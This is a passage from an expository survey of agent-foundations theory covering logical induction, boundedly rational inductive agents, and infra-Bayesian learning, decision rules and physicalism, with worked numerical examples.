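Here "past" and "future" are strings of the agent's inputs and outputs, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints a string. In the second term, the program can also read the past. An agent that outputs only zeros has an interactivity near 0, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that outputs 1,000 coin flips also scores near 0, because the past does not help to predict them. An agent that repeats a complicated 1,000-bit block from its past scores close to 1,000.

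Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets upper and lower bounds on its maximum interactivity. Since $K$ is not computable, they replace it in practice with prediction errors. The agent tries to make the difference between the errors of a predictor that keeps learning and those of a frozen copy large. If the agent stops learning, the difference is zero. They prove that an agent with this objective is limited by its finite capacity and suboptimal if it stops learning.

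They tested the objective on agents that observed only their own actions. A deep network with ordinary nonlinear units soon failed to produce anything predictable. A deep network with only linear units kept producing a slowly changing wave that the learning predictor could follow and the frozen one could not. Adding layers greatly raised its interactivity, while widening them helped only slightly.

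These results rely on a less general definition of an agent than Orseau and Ring's. Damage can still count as an input that alters the internal state, but the definition fixes which cells belong to the agent, so the agent cannot drift or spread across the grid as Orseau and Ring's can. Interactivity is also a strange goal in itself, since an agent can be highly interactive while achieving nothing. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but they call this thesis speculative. They also suggest that a highly interactive agent could learn other goals, but they have not proved this.

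## Logical induction: beliefs that improve as computation proceeds

Space-time embedded intelligence accounts for the resources that thinking uses, but it doesn't specify what an agent should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. This problem, logical uncertainty, is the third of AIXI's failures, and reflective oracles only sidestep it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses it directly. It gives up both unlimited computation and Bayesian updating over hypotheses whose consequences the reasoner already knows.

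### Why a Bayesian cannot wonder about a digit of π

Suppose a computer is about to print a number. If the number depends on a coin toss we did not see, thinking harder will not help, but probability theory explains how to learn from evidence. If the number is the 87,653rd digit of π, we need no evidence and are uncertain only because we have not yet worked it out.

Probability theory does not allow for the second kind of uncertainty. If $A$ implies $B$, the theory requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be 0. A sensible person would say 10%, but the theory rules out that answer in both cases. Solomonoff induction does not allow for this uncertainty either.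 One of its hypotheses is a program that prints the digits of π, and the mixture uses that program's prediction for the $10^{100}$th digit as though someone had already run it.

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. Mathematicians often face this uncertainty when they have good evidence for a conjecture that they cannot yet prove. Probability theory requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. Some later proposals waived this law until someone proves the implication, but this does not determine what the probabilities should be before then.

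The classic defence of the laws of probability is the *Dutch book* argument, which shows that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who gives it a probability of 10%, so by this standard a rational person has to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the standard by requiring the bookmaker to be a reasonably fast program that does not risk unlimited losses.

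### The market and the criterion

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On each day $n$, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *deductive process* gradually releases theorems. For example, on day $n$ it might release every sentence with a proof of at most $n$ characters from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

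A *trader* is a program that places an order each day to buy or sell shares at the current prices. It is efficient if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The size of its order may depend on all prices so far, including today's, but it must vary continuously with them, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

The deductive process never proves or refutes some sentences, so the theory needs another way to value a trader's holdings. Call an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences a *plausible world* on day $n$ if it agrees, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems released so far. If $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ stands for the cash and shares that change hands on day $i$ at the prices $\mathbb{P}$, and $W(\cdot)$ for their value in world $W$, the trader *exploits* the market if the set

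$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked 5 dollars by then. From that day on, each share is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day, and its total profit grows without limit.

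A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents each and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents each, spending 5 dollars. Once the theorem "$\phi$ or $\psi$" appears, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. The trader doesn't have to determine which sentence is true or what either one means. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the data, whereas a trader can contribute one small piece of logic and ignore everything else.

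### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for any computable deductive process, which proves that one exists. Their algorithm starts by listing every pair of a program and a time limit that is a polynomial in the day number $n$. If a program does not produce a valid order within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader is on this list. Trader number $k$ starts on day $k$, so only finitely many are active on any day.

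Some of these traders would lose unlimited amounts, so the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole number $b$ and gives that copy a budget of $b$ dollars. It scales down any order that could, in some plausible world, lose more than the copy has left, counting past winnings.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. All copies of trader $k$ together can lose at most

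$$\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} b\, 2^{-k-b} = 2 \cdot 2^{-k}$$

dollars. That is 1 dollar for the first trader and about a fifth of a cent for the tenth, so an early place on the list works like a high prior probability. The whole combination can lose at most 2 dollars. If any efficient trader exploited the prices, then so would its copy with a large enough budget, and its unlimited profits would outweigh the 2 dollars the others might lose. So it is enough to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

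To find these prices, we start with any prices for the finitely many sentences in the combined trader's order. We raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys shares in a sentence only if they cost $1 and sells them only if the price is $0. Neither trade can make a profit in any world.

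For example, suppose two equally weighted traders disagree about a sentence with price $p$. The first buys $2(0.8 - p)$ shares and the second buys $0.2 - p$, where a negative number means selling. The total is $1.8 - 3p$, which is zero at $p = 0.6$. At that price, the first trader buys 0.4 shares from the second. If the sentence turns out to be false, the first loses 24 cents to the second.

The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world on day $n$. These gains add up to less than 1 dollar over all time.

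The existence proof for reflective oracles also uses a fixed-point theorem, but it has to satisfy infinitely many queries at once, and nobody can tell when an approximation is close. A logical inductor needs prices for only finitely many sentences each day, and a program can check whether a proposed list of prices works. (The reflective universal inductor, despite its name, relies on an oracle.)

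### A price stuck at one half

Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the $A(n)$th digit of π is a 7", where $A(n)$ grows so fast that nobody can calculate the digit by day $n$. Suppose that a tenth of these sentences are true and that no efficient rule can select a subset with a higher or lower proportion of true sentences. Let the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ be 0.5 for every $n$.

A trader can sell a share for 50 cents and owe 1 dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. That costs 10 cents on average, so the expected profit is 40 cents. But selling a share every day would be reckless. By day 1,000, the deductive process may have reached only three of the digits, and in one plausible world the other 997 are all 7s. In that world the trader has lost about 500 dollars, and the possible loss keeps growing.

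The trader therefore sells one share and waits until the deductive process has reached that digit before selling another. After 100 completed sales, it has received 50 dollars and paid out about 10. The one open share puts at most 50 cents more at risk. A run of early 7s might cost the trader a few dollars, but its losses are bounded while its profits grow without limit. It therefore exploits the market, which means that a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 0.5.

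Orders must vary continuously with the price, so the trader sells nothing at prices up to 0.15, a full share at 0.20 or above, and part of a share in between. At first, another trader that always values these sentences at 0.5 may keep the price high by buying. If the two trade at 0.30, the buyer loses an average of 20 cents a share, and a copy with 10 dollars can afford only about 50 such losses. As these buyers run out of money, the price falls to about 0.15. A second trader that buys below 0.05 keeps it from falling much below that, and traders with narrower margins push it towards 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ converges to 0.10.

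The example also suggests how slow this can be. The trader may have to wait an enormous time for each digit, and meanwhile the price can be wrong again.

### What the theorems promise

The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader programmed with those two thresholds could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time, without having to predict when the price would turn. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

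Getting theorems right in the limit is easy, since one could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors also learn patterns before proofs are found. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. By day $n$, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that the output for input $n$ is one of these three numbers, even if running the program would take until day $2^n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Even when the inductor cannot predict which of the three outputs is correct, their prices add to nearly 1, because otherwise a trader would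 buy or sell all three together.

No theorem gives a day by which any of this happens. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23, so the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day.

Calibration also comes with a condition. If infinitely many of the sentences have a price near 0.8, and the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8. If the fraction keeps swinging, it only has to come near 0.8 infinitely often. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true if one distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is right for each of them. Yet after a block of a million true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and after a block of ten million false ones, at most 10% are. (Kusum's calibration theorem for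 the reflective predictor holds on every sequence, but that predictor needs an oracle.)

A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own prices. Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day $n$ is below 0.8. If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above 0.8, the sentence would be false and they would sell it. The price therefore converges to 0.8 and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. A reflective oracle avoids the same kind of paradox by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor gives a definite price.

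The inductor's current probability for a sentence also approaches its expected future probability, so it does not predict a change in a particular direction. Conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold, because the inductor should not rely on its later probabilities for sentences like $\chi_n$.

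This bears on the Löbian obstacle, which stopped an agent from proving that a successor with the same axioms was trustworthy. A logical inductor that uses the Peano axioms becomes confident in their consistency from experience. For any computable function $f$, by day $n$ it is nearly certain that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction. It never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent, because they cannot prove their own consistency. More generally, if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, and end up with unlimited shares for at most 1 dollar.

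Garrabrant and colleagues do not show that this form of trust would let an agent approve its own rewrites. They say the subject deserves its own paper.

### Better than Solomonoff, after infinite time

A logical inductor can also predict observations. Add to the language an endless supply of new symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$, each of which may be true or false and about which the axioms imply nothing. Let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the claim that the first symbols match the string $x$. Then there is a constant $C > 0$ such that, for every finite string $x$,

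$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) \;\geq\; C\, M(x)$$

where $M$ is Solomonoff's mixture. The limiting prices therefore inherit Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable source, with at most a fixed number of extra bits of log loss.

However, $M$ does not dominate $\mathbb{P}_\infty$. A *completion* of the Peano axioms is a consistent way to declare every sentence of arithmetic true or false. The set of all completions has positive probability under $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ but zero under $M$. This is possible because $M$ is lower semicomputable, while $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is only limit computable.

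This result compares Solomonoff induction with prices that the inductor reaches only after infinite time. On any finite day, the inductor has only an approximation. It can learn from data by *conditioning*, which means dividing the price of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" by the price of $\psi$ to get the probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for the old axioms plus $\psi$, so all the theorems still apply. Early on, though, the ratio can exceed 100%. An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might price "$\phi$ and $\psi$" at 0.12 and $\psi$ at 0.01, which gives 1,200%, and the definition caps this at 100%.

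Unlike AIXI, the algorithm is computable, but it is far too slow to use. To set prices for 50 sentences, it may have to check each list of prices against $2^{50}$ combinations of true and false, or about a million billion. Even if prices were limited to whole cents, there would be about $10^{100}$ lists. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the inductors as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They intend logical induction as an ideal for judging practical methods, as Solomonoff induction is for ordinary prediction.

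Solomonoff induction bounds the total error in terms of the length of the true hypothesis, but logical induction has no comparably useful bound. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task requires. The theory guarantees nothing about the beliefs that an agent with one hour to decide will have by the end of that hour.

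### Why good beliefs are not yet a decision rule

Logical inductors would be useful to agents that now act only on proofs. One example from the literature on cooperation between programs is *FairBot*, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that versions with a limited budget either find the proof in time or do not, and it presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities between these two outcomes.

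A logical inductor takes no actions, receives no rewards, and does not choose which sentences to consider. An agent could use its probabilities to calculate the expected reward of each action and take the best one. Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that this approach has a problem with *counterfactuals*, claims about what would happen if the agent did something it will not do.

Suppose the inductor is nearly certain that the agent will not press the left button, and prices "the agent presses left" at 0.001. The price of "the agent presses left and gets the reward" then lies somewhere between 0 and 0.001. Any error within that range is tiny, so traders gain almost nothing by correcting it. But the agent divides the second price by the first, and the result can be anything from 0 to 1. If the result is low, the agent does not press left and, as with the island swimmer, nobody finds out what would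 have happened.

If the agent occasionally pressed every button at random, the small price would not vanish. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept that this would work but think it unsatisfactory to require rational agents to randomize. They instead start from decisions and use a different kind of market.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

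In their theory, an agent faces a finite set of options in each round, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Nothing defines what the other options would have paid. The agent also estimates its reward in advance. A *hypothesis* recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

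- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent tests the hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some rounds, and the hypothesis's record, $\sum (\text{reward} - \text{promise})$ over those tests, must fall towards minus infinity across the rounds in which the agent turns it down.

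Suppose that in each round one option pays a distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount $x$. The hypothesis "take $x$ and expect $x$" is always accurate, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x$. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" slightly underestimates the average payoff, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same goes for 0.499 and so on. The agent must therefore expect at least the larger of $x$ and 1/2, and by the first condition it must actually earn this much on average. To do so, it must in nearly every round take the digit when $x$ is below 1/2 and take $x$ when $x$ is above 1/2.

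Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. In round $n$, hypothesis $i$ also receives an allowance of, for example, $1/(n\,i^2)$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound, so a bankrupt one can eventually bid again, but the combined allowance paid to all hypotheses in a round shrinks to zero.

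A standard agent that knows every logical fact cannot choose consistently between the following two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option here, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will choose, the other is worth more. A BRIA learns to take the safe option in nearly every round, because that option always pays the 1/2 predicted by the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 1/2". Learning theorists often judge an agent by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of what other choices would have earned. By that standard, the BRIA seems to lose 1/2 each round, but it could never have collected that money, because the risky option pays 0 whenever the BRIA chooses it.

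A BRIA is never in its own hypothesis class if the class contains everything computable within some time limit. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice and estimate, recommend a different option, and promise slightly more than the estimate. The agent would reject it every time without ever testing it. AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses for a similar reason, but the gap is much smaller for a BRIA, which can run within the hypotheses' time limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. The gap also does less harm, because the criterion only requires a hypothesis to deliver the rewards it promises, not to describe the world correctly.

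The theory allows two BRIAs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. Take the earlier payoffs, before scaling them to fit between 0 and 1: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. If both usually cooperate, each expects about 3, so it must have evidence against the hypothesis "defect and expect 3.1". Defecting against a cooperator yields 5, so the average payoff in tests of this hypothesis can fall short of 3.1 only if the opponent also defects in at least nearly half of them, far more often than in other rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that pairs of agents with suitable behaviour exist, but not that two separately designed BRIAs would cooperate. Pairs that almost always defect also satisfy the criterion.

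Like those of logical inductors, the guarantees of BRIAs hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make the agent's beliefs logically coherent. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomizes its actions. A BRIA must also keep testing hypotheses that promise enough reward, even if one of them recommends an irreversible action. And because it considers only the reward in the current round, it has no reason to give up a little reward now for much more later, whereas AIXI would make that trade.

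## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly right

Reflective oracles preserve the grain of truth by making an agent's hypotheses as powerful as the world they describe. A real agent is far smaller than its world, so the hypotheses it can handle will not include the true description of that world. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who also writes as Diffractor) introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. The agent then needs a hypothesis that is true of the part it describes, which is much easier to find.

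### Hypotheses that leave things open

An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over everything the agent might observe. Convex means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For example, the rule that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before it corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this rule probability 1, however they treat the odd-numbered bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no hypothesis for this rule alone.

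Another incomplete model might be that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4 every day. The set then contains every distribution in which the chance of rain, given the weather so far, stays within that interval. The chance might be 0.3 every day, or it might vary in a way that no program can compute. A Bayesian could put a prior on the possible weather patterns, but would have to decide how likely each one is. Economists call uncertainty without such probabilities *Knightian*, after Frank Knight. Sets of probabilities are an old way to represent it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces their history.

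Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proved that a forecaster can learn from such models. Take any countable list of them. For a model $M$ on the list, let $M_n(x_{1:n})$ be the set of forecasts that $M$ still allows after the data $x_{1:n}$. Then there is a forecaster $F$ such that, whenever the true distribution belongs to $M$, with probability 1

$$d_n\big(F(x_{1:n}),\, M_n(x_{1:n})\big) \to 0$$

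where $d_n$ measures the distance from the forecast to the nearest allowed one. If several models on the list are true, the forecasts converge to each of them.

The theorem requires the possible observations at each step to form a compact space, as any finite set does. The sets $M_n$ must be convex, contain the true conditional distribution and depend on the data in a suitably closed way. Such sets always exist if there are finitely many possible observations. The theorem assumes nothing about the features that the model leaves open, so an adversary may choose them in response to the forecasts.

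The proof uses a betting market like the one in logical induction. Suppose the forecast for rain is 0.5, but the true chance is always between 0.2 and 0.4. A gambler who sells a 1-dollar bet on rain for 50 cents gains at least 10 cents on average, whatever the exact chance is. Because the model's set of probabilities is convex, such a bet exists whenever a forecast lies outside it. No gambler can keep winning in this market, so forecasts outside the set must eventually disappear.

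This kind of convergence is weaker than in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, because the distance $d_n$ can give little weight to the far future. In the copying example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the rule will hold at any fixed number of steps ahead, but not necessarily that it will hold forever. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. (Kusum's theorem on interval rules does, but for a predictor that needs a reflective oracle.)

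### Choosing by the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case that its model allows:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in M}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

Suppose the agent has the rain model and must choose between a bet that pays 10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays 4 if it stays dry. The rain bet is worth between 2 and 4 on average, and the dry bet between 2.4 and 3.2. The agent compares the lowest values, 2 and 2.4, and bets on dry weather. A Bayesian who settled on a 0.3 chance of rain would value the bets at 3 and 2.8 and choose rain. If the agent can split its stake, it should put 2/7 on rain and 5/7 on dry, which pays 20/7 (about 2.86) whether or not it rains.

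The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. Suppose it gives equal weight to this model and to another in which the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. It averages the worst-case values from the two models, so the rain bet is worth $(2+6)/2 = 4$.

Updating is harder. If the agent applied Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its set, it could abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal probability. After red, the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a gamble, and after green it has no choice to make. It has no probabilities for which of two worlds it is in:

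| | Green light | Red light, gamble | Red light, sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World X | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| World Y | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Before the light changes, a plan to gamble is worth 0.5 in both worlds. A plan to take the sure payment is worth 0.7 in X but only 0.2 in Y, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it sees red and considers only what can still happen, the gamble's worst case is 0 and it switches to the sure payment.

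Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping account of the branch that did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the rule for finitely many outcomes. Each element of the agent's belief is a distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a reward function $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, it keeps the part of $\mu$ inside $L$ and moves the expected reward from outside $L$ into the offset:

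$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu\,\mathbf{1}_L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-\mathbf{1}_L)\,f]\big)$$

In the example, world X gets an offset of 0.5 and world Y gets none. The gamble is still worth 0.5 in both worlds and the sure payment still has a worst case of 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling does not affect the choice. The agent stays consistent by counting a reward it can no longer receive, which some people will find strange. With a single distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

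The introduction to AXRP's 2021 podcast interview with Kosoy mentions the related aim of coping with environments that can simulate what the agent will do. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. In Aryal and colleagues' version, a visible box contains 1 dollar, and a closed box contains 10 dollars only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the visible box behind. Kosoy and Appel's method treats each possible prediction as a separate environment and gives the agent infinite reward if it acts against the prediction. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores environments that would give it infinite reward. It therefore expects 10 dollars from taking only the closed box and 1 dollar from taking both, so it takes only the closed box.

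The agent that Aryal and colleagues built does this whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is optimal. This is a weak test, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and any agent that scored whole policies with that information would make the same choice.

### Guarantees for an agent smaller than its world

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study agents that must learn which model is true while acting. A model now assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations. In each round the agent acts, an adversary picks any distribution from that action's set, and the agent observes a result. If $M$ is a true model, the agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

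$$T \cdot \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

The first term is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew $M$ but not the adversary's choices. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average reward eventually comes close to that level or exceeds it.

Low regret against a single model can be an easy standard to meet. If the chance of rain is in fact 0.35 every day, an agent that always bets on dry weather earns 2.6 a day and beats its guarantee of 2.4, although the rain bet would have earned 3.5. But several models can be true of the same world. If the agent's class also includes the model in which the chance of rain is between 0.35 and 0.4, low regret against that model requires an average of nearly 3.5 a day, so the agent has to switch to the rain bet. The agent therefore needs to be pessimistic only about what none of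 its models describes. The strength of the theory's guarantee depends on which models in the class are true. The model in which anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing.

Researchers often judge agents against the best policy in hindsight instead. Appel and Kosoy point out that for some multi-step problems, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the number of steps, which their weaker standard avoids.

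Most of the results concern *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same options, called arms. Kosoy proved the first bounds for incomplete models in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Appel and Kosoy improved those bounds and added problems that unfold over several steps. Their learner forecasts with a market in which each model has a bettor and one extra bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than forecast. The extra bettor is necessary because a forecast can satisfy a true model and still be too high. If an arm's true model allows any average reward above 0.7 and the arm yields 0.8, a steady forecast of 0.9 is too high but never violates the model.

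None of these learners was guaranteed to run fast. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case with a polynomial-time learner. Their bound on total regret over $T$ rounds grew as $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

| Source | Problem | Regret, without logarithms | Proved to run fast? |
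|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | linear bandits, model class of dimension $Z$ | $Z^2\sqrt{T}$ | no |
| Appel and Kosoy | the same | $Z\sqrt{T}$ | no |
| Appel and Kosoy | $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions | $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$ | no |
| Kosoy and Pathak | linear bandits whose arms and outcomes each fill a ball | $\sqrt{T}$ | yes |

(The bounds for bandits also depend on geometric quantities that the table leaves out.)

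Kosoy and Pathak's learner combines worst-case reasoning with exploration. It keeps a region of outcomes it has reason to think possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case inside that region. It is therefore pessimistic about the kinds of outcome it has seen and optimistic about the rest. If the results fall far enough outside the region, the learner enlarges it. This happens only about $\log T$ times, because each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size. The learner never has to learn about bad outcomes that the adversary could cause but doesn't.

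The fast case is narrow, because Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball. This is a serious limitation, since the probabilities of three or more separate outcomes, such as rain, snow and sun, form a simplex. With a simplex, finding the best arm is hard even when the true model is known. They also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

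All these bounds assume that the agent can try an action and keep learning afterwards. A bandit learner always gets another round, and in the multi-step problems each episode starts afresh. The bounds therefore do not cover a robot that can destroy itself while learning, for example by dropping an anvil on itself.

The more Wyeth looks into infra-Bayesianism, the more promising he finds it compared with attempts to assign probabilities to unfinished computations. But he thinks researchers who invent algorithms with provable guarantees may still lack a good model of a superintelligence, which could invent better algorithms than theirs.

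### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, which handles only small problems where the state doesn't change. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case without assigning a probability to the world being risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that do assign one.

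When 99% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, both agents had a median regret of 9.6. When the Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were risky, its median regret rose to about 610 and it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm nearly every time and had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

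The comparison overstates the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage. The reported regrets imply that about one pull in a hundred sets off the trap, so a Bayesian choosing by expected reward would also avoid the trapped arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above about 4%. A moderately cautious prior would have prevented most of the damage without a new decision theory.

The losses in safe worlds come partly from the researchers' decision to put "safe" and "risky" inside one incomplete model, which makes the agent always plan for the worse of the two. Appel and Kosoy's learner could instead treat them as two separate models. It would then have to do well in whichever was true, but it might have to pull the dangerous arm to find out which. The formalism leaves this choice to the designer, and the choice matters a great deal for an agent in a dangerous world.

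### Physics without a privileged observer

The infra-Bayesian agents described so far still have AIXI's boundary. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which removes it.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later revision of the theory, illustrates how the boundary affects an agent's beliefs with the hypothesis that a constant of physics will double as soon as every pixel in the agent's camera has the same colour. AIXI describes the world through its percepts, so this hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics and gets far too much weight. Stated in terms of particles and fields, the hypothesis would be very long, because it would have to describe the complicated arrangement of matter that makes up the camera.

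A physicalist hypothesis is a convex set of joint distributions over the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. One of those programs is the agent's own source code, whose outputs are the agent's actions. The agent locates itself by working out where the universe runs that program.

An operation called the *bridge transform* determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if something physical depends on its output. If nobody has ever multiplied 7 by 9 and no 63 objects have ever stood in a 7-by-9 grid, then nothing physical depends on the product, and the universe has not run that computation.

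The transform also handles partial dependence. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if it prints 1 and with probability 0.3 if it prints 0. Whatever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.1. These add up to 0.4, the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running. The agent can therefore be at least 60% sure that the universe runs the program. This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. If it had a single probability distribution, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

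This addresses the second of AIXI's failures, the boundary that nothing can move or damage. The robot's computer is a physical object, and if an anvil crushes it, the universe stops running the robot's program on new histories. However, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that learning guarantees would still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, so radiation that alters the robot's records remains a problem.

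A physicalist agent cares about which programs run and what they output. The original theory's bridge transform could establish that the universe runs a program but never that it does not, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal the program somewhere. An agent that plans for the worst must then assume that any program it dislikes may be running whatever the agent does, so the dislike has no effect on its choices. The theory therefore had an awkward requirement, the *monotonicity principle*, that running more programs never makes an outcome worse.

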